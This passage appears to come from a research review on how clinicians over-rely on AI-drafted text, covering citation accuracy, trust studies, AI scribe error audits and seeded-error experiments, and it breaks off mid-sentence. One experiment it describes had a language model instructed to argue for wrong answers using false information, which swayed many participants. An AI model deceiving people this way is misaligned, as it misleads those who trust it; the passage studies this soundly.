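Web search does much more to prevent fabricated citations than to prevent claims that the cited sources don't support. *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024) found that models without web access gave valid links only 40% to 70% of the time. GPT-4 with search invented no links, but nearly half of its responses contained at least one claim its sources did not support.

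*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 800 medical questions and compared 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements had no support in the sources it cited. An unsupported statement may still be true. For example, a model can give a correct dose but cite a paper that doesn't mention it, so a reader can't use that paper to verify the dose.

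Singh and Chandrasekhar examined how bad references relate to wrong answers. In August 2025, they asked GPT-5 to answer 203 questions from an American exam for trainee orthopaedic surgeons and give one reference for each answer. It got 159 right (78%), more than the average final-year trainee. A reviewer checked the references for all 44 wrong answers and 44 randomly chosen right ones. The reviewer found fabricated or unsupported references for 22 of the 44 wrong answers and 7 of the 44 right ones.

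The paper reports that a third of references were bad, but wrong answers made up half of its sample and only about a fifth of the exam. If the right answers that the reviewer didn't check had bad references at the same rate as those the reviewer did check, about 25 of the 159 right answers would have bad references. Adding the 22 wrong answers with bad references gives about 47 of 203, or 23%.

Based on the same figures, checking a reference would help a doctor judge whether an answer is wrong. The chance of a wrong answer is 22% before the check. It rises to 47% (22 of 47) if the reference is fabricated or does not support what the model wrote, and falls to 14% (22 of 156) if the reference is real and does support it. Checking is worthwhile, but it would not catch the 22 wrong answers with sound references, whose misleading citations are the hardest kind to detect. These estimates are rough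 because they depend on one reviewer's judgement and a single run of the exam.

### Reassurance without reading

People tend to trust an answer more when it has references, even irrelevant ones. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people put their own questions to a chatbot and rate their trust in each answer out of ten. Some people saw no citations, and others saw one or five. Some of those who saw citations were given links chosen at random from other people's questions. Random citations also raised trust, though less than relevant ones did, and five citations raised it no more than one did.

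Of the 197 participants who saw citations, 83 checked at least one, which only meant holding the mouse over a number to see the web address. Participants checked citations for only 9.8% of the answers that had any. When they checked random citations, their average trust was 7.55, about the same as the 7.73 for answers with no citations. Perhaps glancing at an irrelevant address was enough to remove the reassurance, but people who were already doubtful may also have been more likely to look.

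The largest experiment gives less reason to worry about medical questions. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed AI search summaries to 4,927 Americans and found that links raised trust as much when they were broken or invented as when they were valid. But the effect was significant for only three of the nine topics, which did not include universal healthcare or vaccine schedules. It was also stronger among people without a college degree. Both experiments measured the trust people reported, not whether anyone gave up a right answer for a wrong one.

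### Forty-six physicians, 736 decisions

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) did observe this in doctors who had to judge every source, in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They built a system called CORA, which searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, gives the most relevant passages to a language model, and displays the model's answer with the passages it used.

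The 46 physicians came from 21 countries, and 20 of them had at least ten years' experience after specialist training. Each first answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease without help. They then saw CORA's answer and up to five passages, marked each passage as supporting that answer or not, and either kept or changed their own answer. The researchers hid the names of the guidelines and textbook so that the sources' reputations would not affect how physicians judged the text.

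The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, or from 521 right answers to 608. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. CORA was wrong in 17 of those 23 cases. In the other six, CORA gave the same right answer as the physician, who then changed to a wrong one.

The two reliance rates were almost equal:

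Relative AI reliance = 110 ÷ 171 = 64.3%

Relative self-reliance = 31 ÷ 48 = 64.6%

Physicians who were wrong at first switched to CORA's right answer about two-thirds of the time, and those who were right at first resisted its wrong answer about as often. Both rates depended heavily on whether the physician thought at least one passage supported CORA's answer.

| | Saw a supporting passage | Saw none |
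|---|---|---|
| Physician first wrong, CORA right: switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician first right, CORA wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians gave up a right answer in 15 of 23 cases when they thought a passage supported CORA's wrong one, and in 2 of 25 when they didn't. Chanda and colleagues argue that a passage that is on topic but doesn't establish the answer may be more dangerous than no support, because it makes the answer look verifiable.

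The physicians' behaviour was more reasonable than these figures suggest. In cases where only one of the two, the physician or CORA, was right, CORA was right in 121 of 144 (84%) when the physician saw a supporting passage and in 50 of 75 (67%) when the physician saw none. Perceived support was therefore evidence that CORA was right, and a physician with nothing else to go on would have had good reason to follow it.

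In total, physicians 61 times rejected good advice that would have corrected a wrong answer, and 17 times gave up a right answer when the advice was bad. The counts imply that CORA alone was right in 644 of 736 decisions (87.5%), so physicians did worse with its help than it did by itself. This was not appropriate reliance by the strict standard of Schemmer and colleagues, which requires the human and AI together to do better than either alone.

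### Why perceived support may not be the cause

The study found an association between perceived support and giving up a right answer, but the researchers did not randomly assign support. Physicians judged for themselves whether a passage supported CORA's answer, after seeing that answer. A physician who found a wrong answer convincing might have read the passage generously for that reason, in which case the change of mind would have caused the rating rather than resulted from it. Another physician who was sure of the right answer might have read the same passage sceptically. The physicians' initial confidence would then explain both their ratings and their final answers.

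Chanda and colleagues tried to prevent this by telling physicians to judge support separately from whether the answer was right, and repeated the instruction above every rating. That probably helped, but people can't easily set aside what they already believe when they read a passage.

The number of cases is also small. In a group of 23 decisions, one physician's choice changes the rate by more than four percentage points. The 95% confidence intervals for the rate of keeping a right answer were 17% to 53% with perceived support and 79% to 100% without it. The intervals don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference, but the true difference could be much smaller than 57 points.

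Those 48 decisions also came from a limited set of questions. Three physicians rated each of 192 questions, and the published percentages imply that CORA got about 24 wrong. For about 11 of the 24, most of the physicians thought a passage supported CORA's answer. The confidence intervals allow for differences between physicians but not between questions, so a few unusually misleading questions could have produced much of the result.

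The study also cannot show whether citations made overreliance worse overall, because every physician saw them. When none of the cited passages supported a wrong answer, physicians resisted it 92% of the time. They may have resisted it just as often without any passages, or the lack of support may have made them doubt the answer. If so, citations protected physicians in some cases, even if they misled them in others.

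### Sources that reduced overreliance

In a preregistered experiment, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*) assigned sources at random and found that the sources helped. They asked 308 Americans eight hard factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from an AI called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three clickable sources, some with both and some with neither.

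| What accompanied the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When answers came without explanations or sources, people agreed with wrong ones more often than right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources alone raised agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10.

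A clinician who asks a chatbot a question usually gets an explanation and sources together. In this experiment, people who got both agreed with wrong answers about as often as people who saw only a "yes" or "no". The sources roughly offset the harm that the explanation did.

### What could reconcile the two studies

The findings conflict less than they appear to because the two studies made different comparisons. Kim and colleagues compared answers with and without sources, while Chanda and colleagues compared sources that physicians found supportive with sources that they did not. Sources could reduce overreliance on average and still increase it when they appear to support a wrong answer.

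The sources also differed. Kim and colleagues found that the sources in their study were all real and relevant, and mostly accurate. They had prompted a model to argue for each wrong answer, so an accurate source would often contradict that answer. In the exit questionnaire, 45 participants wrote that they had rejected Theta's answer because it conflicted with the sources. CORA's passages, however, were the ones its model had used to reach its answer. If an ambiguous passage led the model to a wrong answer, it could easily lead a physician to the same one. Misleading citations were therefore probably more common in the study of physicians.

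In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had sources but didn't open them, and 19.5% when there were no sources. Participants chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful. Even they answered incorrectly 63% of the time, although the source they opened was probably accurate.

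The physicians had to judge every passage, so failing to open the sources can't explain their errors. Reading a passage seems to have helped them when it clearly failed to support the answer, but to have helped little when it appeared to support it. If so, opening a source should protect clinicians much less against misleading citations than against unsupported ones. Chanda and colleagues suggest an experiment that could test this. Researchers would pair right and wrong answers with evidence that supports them, contradicts them or merely concerns the same topic, and compare these with answers that have no citations.

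Differences in knowledge may also have mattered. Kim and colleagues chose questions whose answers most people didn't know, whereas the physicians got 71% right by themselves. In the 48 cases where the physicians were right and CORA was wrong, switching to CORA's answer meant abandoning knowledge, or at least a good guess. The experiment with Theta could not detect such switches, because participants saw Theta's answer before giving their own.

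A doctor at work may behave more like the online participants than like physicians who had to rate every passage. Kim and colleagues also watched 16 people use ChatGPT while thinking aloud, who opened sources 64% of the time, compared with 26% in the online experiment. Being watched probably made them check sources more often.

Explanations might also discourage checking. When Theta's answer was wrong, people opened a source in 27.9% of cases if the answer came without an explanation and 22.1% if it came with one. However, the overall effect of explanations on clicking sources was small and could be due to chance. If the effect is real, the reasons given in a draft might make a doctor a little less likely to open the prescription chart.

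### The evidence behind an alert

Risk scores seldom display anything that a clinician could mistake for proof. Mrs Hale's score of 0.31 comes with no passage that appears to show her kidneys will deteriorate. Some systems, however, show a heat map or a measure of the model's confidence. Chanda and colleagues think these can serve as signs of evidence, as citations can, and they cite a study in which heat maps made radiologists quicker to defer to both right and wrong diagnoses.

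Some alerts also have a source, as Mrs Hale's did when it linked to the drug's entry in a reference book. In the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues, students could also open the reference with one click, yet many still followed false alerts. So clinicians were failing to check sources before language models existed.

The people who build an alert choose its reference in advance, and every prescriber who gets the alert sees the same one. If it is wrong, one person can report it and the hospital can fix it for everyone. A chatbot produces its references each time it answers. When Pastucha and colleagues asked the same questions on three consecutive days, they got noticeably different references, so one doctor's check does little to help the next doctor who asks.

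An alert can also show real evidence for a wrong warning, such as an out-of-date filtration rate, but the date on the blood test would show that the result was old. To find the problem with the guideline the chatbot cited, Mrs Hale's doctor would have to work out that its recommendation wasn't meant for someone with kidneys like hers.

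## Does experience teach people when to distrust prose, as it does with alerts?

A doctor can often tell at once that an alert is false. If the software warns that Mrs Hale is allergic to a drug she has taken for years, the doctor knows the warning is wrong before closing it, and may see another like it within the hour. The wrong dose in her discharge letter is harder to notice because it looks like the correct statements around it. Her family doctor might follow the letter and prescribe three times the intended amount of gabapentin, and three weeks later she might become drowsy and fall again. If another hospital treated her and blamed the fall on her age, the doctor who signed the letter would never hear about the error.

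Clinicians don't learn everything from experience with alerts either. A doctor who overrides a correct alert may never learn of the harm, so prescribers mostly learn about false alarms. They may also overgeneralize from these, as the doctors in Alabama perhaps did when they dismissed nearly all alerts about life-threatening reactions. But they do regularly see the system make mistakes.

### One error in 120 statements

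Suppose each AI-drafted note contains 40 statements and one note in three has a single error, so one statement in 120 is wrong. A reviewer who checks four random statements per note has a 1 in 10 chance of finding the error in a note that has one. In 30 notes with ten errors, the reviewer would find one on average and sign off on the other nine.

This makes it hard to learn how reliable the model is.

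| Notes that contain an error | Chance of finding no errors in 30 notes | Average number of notes needed to find one |
|---|---|---|
| Every note | 4% | 10 |
| One in three | 36% | 30 |
| One in thirty | 90% | 300 |

A reviewer who finds no errors in 30 notes has some reason to think well of the model, but more than a third of the time, the reviewer would also find none with a model that makes ten times as many errors as the best one in the table. By contrast, a prescriber in the earlier example of 108 alerts has a 99% chance of seeing a false alert in the first two.

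Real reviewers don't check statements at random. A doctor who checks every dose against the prescription chart will catch the error in Mrs Hale's letter, but will learn little about how reliable the other sentences are. AI scribes draft a note from a recording of the patient's visit, and the doctor, who was there, can compare the draft with their memory. Memory helps less with a discharge summary that covers two weeks of other people's work.

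Late feedback may also be hard to use. *AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare* (Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin, 2026) studied the scribe Abridge at an American hospital network. Doctors there can select part of a note and see the matching passage of the transcript, but the network keeps recordings and transcripts for only 30 days. A doctor who hears of a problem six weeks after a visit can no longer check them to see whether the patient misspoke or the scribe got it wrong.

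### An adviser that was never right

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people learn to distrust an AI that keeps misleading them. In each of four experiments, participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. One was whether a billiard ball is smoother than the Earth would be if shrunk to the same size. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again.

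The adviser was usually a language model, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer, using false information if necessary. In the first four discussions, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded how often it changed the participant's mind.

The 123 students in the first experiment learned the right answer after each discussion, but the 128 in the second did not. The fifth question was always one the students had felt unsure about.

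| Adviser's record | Followed it, with feedback | Followed it, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Never right | 61% | 89% |

When students got no feedback, an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row was as persuasive as one that had been right four times. Feedback reduced trust in the adviser that had been wrong, but most students still followed its advice.

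The third experiment made persuasion harder. The fifth question was now one the participant had already answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average, and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. The researchers randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or not, and to either talk with the AI or see only a one-line hint stating its answer.

| | Adviser always right before | Adviser never right before |
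|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, without feedback | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint, without feedback | 19% | 16% |

People without feedback didn't distinguish the bad adviser from the good one. The gap between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance, so there is no good evidence that they preferred the bad one.

The 67% is more worrying for anyone who hopes feedback will solve the problem. Feedback had correctly taught these participants that the adviser was reliable, and two-thirds of them then gave up a right answer for the adviser's only wrong one. Among those who had the same adviser but no feedback, 38% did. Feedback seems to have taught people how often the adviser was right rather than how to recognise a false argument. Since most statements in AI drafts are true, a doctor who got perfect feedback on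 every one might end up checking less.

Conversations changed people's answers 42% of the time, compared with 17% for hints. This is some of the best evidence that people find reasons in prose more persuasive than a bare statement from the same source, although the adviser could also answer objections, which a drafted letter can't do. But on the researchers' main measure, the adviser's record mattered about as much for hints as for conversations, though a secondary measure, the change in people's confidence, showed a borderline difference. So prose doesn't seem to stop people from learning from an adviser's record. If clinicians learn to distrust alerts but not drafts, the likelier reason is that they notice false alerts in the course of their work but not false sentences.

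People may also notice errors without drawing any conclusion about the source. In the third experiment's early conversations without feedback, participants who disagreed with the adviser switched to its answer 81% of the time when it was true and 48% when it was false. Although they resisted about half of the false claims, they trusted the adviser no less at the end. Jones and colleagues suggest that people can be sure enough to keep their own answer without being sure enough to decide that the adviser is unreliable. A doctor might similarly correct the gabapentin dose in Mrs Hale's letter and still trust the rest of it.

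The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, and all participants got feedback. They ended up with the adviser's answer 83% of the time when the adviser was GPT-5 and 65% of the time when it was human. GPT-5 was already that persuasive in its first conversation, before participants had any feedback on its answers. Jones and colleagues conclude that people start out trusting language models and lose that trust only when they see the models fail.

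These percentages should not be applied to hospitals. The participants in the first three experiments were psychology students at one university, who earned nothing for right answers and were supposed to answer without looking anything up. The questions were puzzles, the format was chat, and the model argued for answers it had been assigned. All five conversations took place in one session, whereas a doctor may read drafts for years. Participants got either immediate, certain feedback or none, while feedback in hospitals falls somewhere in between. The finding that learning depends on feedback is more likely to hold for clinicians than the size of any effect is. Expertise might help them, but participants who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about physics, logic or probability were no better at resisting the adviser.

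### Watching for something that seldom happens

Engineers met a similar problem in aircraft cockpits. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people monitor an automated system for failures while they did other flying tasks. Participants caught fewer failures when the system's reliability stayed constant than when it varied. When monitoring was their only task, they caught failures very efficiently regardless of the system's reliability. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) also linked this complacency to competition for attention in a review, and reported that it affects experts as well as novices.

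*Humans and Automation* lists workload and the reliability and consistency of automation among the factors that affect how well people monitor it. A doctor who signs AI-drafted letters between patients has many competing tasks. The drafts may also be fairly consistent in quality, with an occasional error among good sentences but no run of bad drafts to put the doctor on guard. False alarms, by contrast, lead people to neglect automation, so the same clinician could ignore a correct alert and yet sign a letter that contains an error.

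Research on visual search gives another reason to expect trouble, because people miss more targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the experiment that began this work, in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that trained radiologists and airport baggage screeners show the same effect, and that it is hard to reduce.

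Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They found no reliable change in people's ability to tell a target from its surroundings when targets became rare. However, the amount of evidence people wanted before reporting a target changed by 1.8 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14), which is a very large effect. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so the true figure may be lower. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, put more weight on lapses of attention, based on an experiment with 60 people.

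Caruso and colleagues also found that the shift was larger when people learned after each trial whether they had been right. Most of this feedback confirmed that there was nothing to find. This fits the 67% in the experiment with the reliable adviser. In both cases, people learned from accurate feedback what usually happens, which didn't help them with the exception. Because feedback made the shift larger, laboratory studies may also overstate the effect for clinicians, who seldom get feedback on each sentence.

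None of these experiments involved reading prose, and it isn't clear whether the rarity of errors in a draft should be measured per statement or per note. In the invented example, errors occur in fewer than 1% of statements but in 33% of notes. Errors are therefore extremely rare if doctors treat each sentence as a separate search, but fairly common if they treat the whole note as one search, in which case the effect should be modest. If a model made an error in only one note out of 30, though, the rate per note would be about 3%, which is in the range that most of the experiments tested.

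So reviewers will probably catch a smaller share of errors as models improve. This doesn't mean that more errors will reach patients:

Errors left after review = errors in the drafts × share that reviewers miss

Suppose 1,000 notes contain 333 errors and reviewers miss 60% of them, which leaves about 200. If a better model makes only 33 errors and reviewers, now less careful, miss 90% of them, about 30 remain. Even if reviewers stopped checking, only 33 would remain. Weaker checking could cancel out the benefit of a small improvement in the model, but not one this large.

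A better model may make fewer errors, but those that remain may be more plausible or more serious. Hospitals may also give the model harder documents to write because they expect doctors to catch its mistakes. They would then be relying on doctors whose checking had weakened because the model did so well on easier work.

### Do clinicians edit less as they gain experience?

If doctors learned to distrust drafts, we would expect them to edit more as they gained experience. The best data on this come from Aslim and colleagues, who followed 1,868 doctors from May 2024 to November 2025, as a hospital network gave them access to an AI scribe in stages. Doctors who used it kept about 80% to 90% of its text unchanged, and this share stayed roughly steady, so there is no sign that a year of use made them more sceptical.

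Aslim and colleagues also report that physicians accepted more of the text over time, and describe this as deepening reliance. Compared with the first month, the share physicians left unedited was 4.0 percentage points higher after two to five months and 10.8 points higher after six to twelve.

That rise is hard to reconcile with the steady share in the same paper. For primary care physicians, the estimated increase is 30.5 points by the end of the year, yet the charts show their acceptance reaching 80% to 85% almost immediately and staying there. The estimates use 27,639 observations, but the paper lists only about 10,000 from after physicians had access, so they probably include months when physicians weren't using the scribe, which the charts show as zero acceptance. If so, much of the increase may come from physicians starting to use the scribe, not from experienced users editing less.

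Even a real decline in editing could have several causes. Aslim and colleagues suggest that physicians may learn to speak in ways that help the scribe, or that the kinds of visits they record may change. The software could also have improved during those 18 months. Or physicians may have stopped checking as carefully. The study didn't measure errors in the notes, so it can't tell these explanations apart. An invented example shows why the number of edits isn't enough:

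| | Errors in the drafts | Errors corrected | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| A year later, with better drafts | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| A year later, with weaker checking | 10 | 2 | 8 |

Someone who counted only corrections would see the same fall from five to two in both cases.

Most edits aren't corrections of errors. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, analysed 30,000 visits for which an AI scribe had drafted notes. They estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes contained at least one change that the model's inputs did not support, such as something the clinician knew but hadn't said aloud. In *Editing with AI* (2025), doctors revised AI answers to patients' questions. Across 84 revisions, the researchers counted 63 deletions of redundant detail and 43 additions, but only 27 corrections of wrong or ambiguous content. A doctor can therefore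 edit less because they have stopped trimming wordy paragraphs, while still checking doses as carefully as before.

Frequent editing doesn't guarantee better notes either. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), physicians often edited notes about simulated patients. They edited an AI's notes more often than human clinicians' notes, which were much shorter. Across both groups of notes, they believed they had a clinically significant reason to edit in 40% of instances. Independent evaluators found no significant improvement in the quality of care after the edits.

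Unedited notes are just as hard to interpret. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports that physicians left 14.9% of 960 notes unchanged. A commentary in Medical Economics (2026) treats this as a warning sign, because people are tempted to stop checking a tool that is nearly always right. It may be one, but serious errors were rare in that pilot, so most of the unedited notes probably didn't need a serious correction. The differences between physicians are more suggestive. The average share of words they changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Drafts for different specialties vary in quality, but a range that wide probably also reflects personal habits.

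Editing times are slightly more reassuring. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* compared AI-assisted and ordinary notes by the same 164 emergency clinicians. They spent a median of 19.2 minutes actively editing the AI-assisted notes and 18.4 minutes on the ordinary ones, so they don't seem to have just signed what the AI scribe wrote. But these times don't show whether the clinicians were checking facts or rearranging paragraphs.

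Some clinicians do learn from experience to trust AI-drafted notes selectively. *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* found that they sometimes use the AI scribe only for sections they consider more reliable, which is a more precise response than dismissing every alert. But they can learn only from the errors they notice. *For the record*, a review of AI scribes, points out that omissions may be especially hard to spot, so clinicians could come to trust a section that often leaves things out as much as one that is complete.

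## Which errors do clinicians catch and miss in drafted documents?

How well clinicians check AI drafts depends partly on how many errors there are to find. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 consultations through three commercial AI scribes and searched the resulting 565 notes for errors. The consultations involved no real patients. They included 57 conversations between British clinicians and actors, 45 simulated American clinic visits, and 40 consultations written by the researchers. The researchers confirmed at least one error in 177 notes, or 31.3% (95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%).

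Some of the errors were dangerous. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, and one scribe recorded an allergy to aspirin. A doctor who believed the note might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. Another note listed nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug nobody had mentioned, instead of the ibuprofen that the patient took for menstrual cramps. After a telephone call in which the clinician said they couldn't examine the patient, the note described a physical examination of a rash.

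Someone who hadn't heard these consultations would see nothing odd in the notes. Fox and colleagues suspect that signing clinicians would often miss such errors too, but they didn't test this.

The scribes also had no access to a patient record, and they sometimes invented a name, a sex or a date instead of leaving a gap. A hospital's own system would often fill in these details. Without the invented identities and dates, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8%.

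### What counts as an error

Fox and colleagues used AI models to find the errors. One model searched every note twelve times, eleven times for a particular type of error and once for anything else. It proposed 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them as important enough to examine. Two models from different companies then compared each of these with the transcript, with instructions to reject it if they had any defensible reason to, and a third model settled disagreements. This left 618 findings. Some were the same error found by different searches, and the researchers estimate that about 265 were distinct.

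To see how much the result depended on this procedure, they reviewed about a fifth of the notes again by other standards.

| Who reviewed the possible errors | Notes with at least one error |
|---|---|
| The stricter model, told to reject if defensible | 27.8% |
| The more lenient model, given the same instruction | 54.8% |
| Both models, with a third to settle disagreements | 27.8% |
| The stricter model, told to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected | 96.5% |

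So the same notes can have an error rate of 28% by the strict count or 97% by the lenient one, and neither is the true rate. The strict figure is closer to a count of errors that are hard to dispute, while the lenient one includes documentation issues that many doctors would let pass.

Two clinicians checked samples of the results without knowing which possible errors the models had accepted. One, a physician on the research team, agreed with 20 of 21 accepted errors, and the other, who had no part in the study, agreed with all 12 in her sample. But they also judged all 13 of the rejected ones in their samples to be errors. The models may have been too strict, or clinicians may tend to agree when someone points out a possible error, and these samples are not enough to tell which.

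The researchers work at Composo, which builds tools for evaluating AI, so a finding that scribes need careful evaluation is good for its business. They used none of the company's commercial products and published their prompts and findings, so anyone can repeat the procedure on other notes. But they didn't name the scribes or publish the notes, so outsiders can't check the rates for these three products. The headline figure doesn't look exaggerated, since they could have led with 96.5%.

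The audit included no doctor-written notes for comparison. Fox and colleagues cite a study by a scribe company that reported invented content in 31% of its AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes about the same visits.

They also cite a preprint from another scribe company in which an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of AI notes, while unaided clinicians found errors in 6.2% of the same notes. The clinicians may have missed most of the errors even though they were looking for them, or the automated reviewer may have flagged wording that they considered acceptable. In a related study, ten clinicians often disagreed about whether flagged errors were genuine. A doctor who leaves an error in a draft may therefore have overlooked it or may not consider it an error.

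### Four bad replies among eighteen

Seeded errors avoid some of this difficulty because the researchers know in advance what is wrong. Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025) used four seeded errors in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*. In a simulation, they asked 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore and Washington area to review AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages and edit them if needed before "sending" them.

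Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the errors in four drafts. One misspelled a drug's name, and another gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses in reply to a message about a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

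Only five of the 20 physicians caught the error about the child. Epocrates reports that 13 to 15 physicians failed to deal properly with each of the four errors. One physician corrected all four. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average.

Seven to nine of the physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft without changing a word. At least 13 left each error in place, so at least four must have read the draft closely enough to edit it and still sent the error.

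Although 19 of the 20 physicians had just sent at least one faulty reply, 90% agreed in a survey afterwards that the drafts were trustworthy, 75% that they were safe to use, and 70% that they were accurate. Some physicians must therefore have trusted the drafts without agreeing that they were accurate, perhaps because they expected to correct any mistakes themselves.

These are the most alarming results from any study of draft review, but the study had no comparison group of physicians who wrote their own replies, so it can't show how many errors the drafts caused. A physician who didn't know that the vaccination advice had changed would have given the outdated advice without the draft too. Some physicians may have noticed the misspelled drug name and left it because they thought the patient would understand it.

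The cases of the blood clot and the sick child are better evidence of overreliance. The patients' messages contained warning signs that primary care physicians learn to recognise. Presumably more than 25% of the physicians would have recognised them in the child's case if they had read the message without a draft. With a draft about stomach viruses in front of them, physicians no longer have to ask what might be wrong with the child, only whether the reply looks reasonable. Medical Economics lists failure to see other diagnoses once the AI's answer seems plausible as one possible explanation, along with fatigue and a general tendency to trust automation.

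Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians became less vigilant because most of the drafts were good. That may be part of the explanation, but errors weren't rare, as 22% of the drafts had one. The low stakes of a simulation could also have mattered. Physicians with 18 invented messages to get through, and no child at risk of harm, may have checked less carefully than usual, though knowing that researchers would look at their replies could have made them more careful.

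### Inventions removed, abbreviations left

A trial with real patients had more mixed results. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes how researchers randomised 153 children leaving a paediatric emergency department. Doctors assembled the discharge documents from standard templates for some children, and a language model drafted them for the others. The analysis covered 117 children, 58 of them with AI drafts.

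Doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts. They were good at removing claims that the child's record did not support, but poor at correcting abbreviations the model had spelled out wrongly.

| Error in the draft | Number | Corrected | Share corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | 22 | 18 | 82% |
| Wrong expansion of an abbreviation | 22 | 6 | 27% |

The numbers are small, but chance is unlikely to explain a difference this large. If the errors are independent, the 95% confidence intervals are about 61% to 93% for the additions and 13% to 48% for the abbreviations. The intervals would be wider if a few doctors or one abbreviation accounted for many of the errors.

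Suppose a doctor examines a child with stomach pain and types "BS normal", meaning that the bowel sounds were normal. The draft says "blood sugar normal" and adds that the child's mother has asthma, which nobody mentioned. The doctor met the family an hour ago and is likely to notice the asthma because it matches nothing they remember. They may miss the blood sugar error because the sentence reports a normal finding, as they expect. They already know what it is supposed to mean, so they may hardly read the words.

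The asthma error also takes less work to correct. The doctor can delete it in a second, but to correct the blood sugar error, they have to realise where the wording came from and type the right phrase.

Spelling out an abbreviation also hides that someone had to interpret it. Readers can see that "BS normal" is ambiguous, whereas "blood sugar normal" looks like a test result. This is one way fluent prose could make an error harder to see. But the invented asthma would be in equally fluent prose, and doctors removed most errors of that kind, so fluency alone can't explain why they caught one kind of error three times as often as the other.

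The doctors may also have noticed some of the wrong expansions and left them because they were harmless. The researchers rated none of the discrepancies in the 117 final records as seriously consequential. This is reassuring, but only 58 of the records were AI-assisted, and if 5% of such records had a serious discrepancy, a sample of that size would still contain none about one time in 20. Families understood the documents equally well in both groups.

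The doctors corrected 24 of these 44 errors, or 55%, compared with about a third in the simulation by Biro and colleagues. The emergency doctors had just treated the children they were writing about, while the primary care physicians knew only what they were shown. But the errors in the two studies were so different that comparing the two figures reveals little about which doctors were more careful.

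### Drafts that doctors didn't want

Clinicians often don't use the AI drafts they receive, which suggests that fluent text doesn't make them accept whatever they read. Garcia, Ma and colleagues (2024) reported that clinicians in an early pilot at Stanford used only about 20% of the AI-drafted replies to patients. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that use was also low in other hospitals that had tried such drafts with real patients, and that clinicians nearly always had to edit a draft before sending it.

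*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*, also from 2024, gives examples of physicians' edits. One draft took 103 words to tell a patient that their elbow might need an X-ray or physical therapy, that no test results had arrived, and where to look for them. The physician sent a 59-word reply instead. In another case, the physician kept the draft's first paragraph unchanged and added a second with details about the patient.

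Doctors also use AI scribes selectively. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), a randomised trial, physicians given access to one of two scribes used it in about 30% of their visits. They reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally", so they were catching at least some errors.

All this is evidence that clinicians don't accept AI text uncritically, but it doesn't show that they check the drafts they do use. A doctor may reject one draft at a glance because it is long-winded, then send the next without comparing it with the record. In this respect, the 20% is a little like an override rate. Rejecting a reply also takes little effort, because the doctor can write two sentences in its place. Few would discard a two-page discharge letter as readily.

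Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, estimated how much editing the replies need. The Dartmouth researchers compared AI drafts with replies that clinicians had written to the same messages, and calculated two shares:

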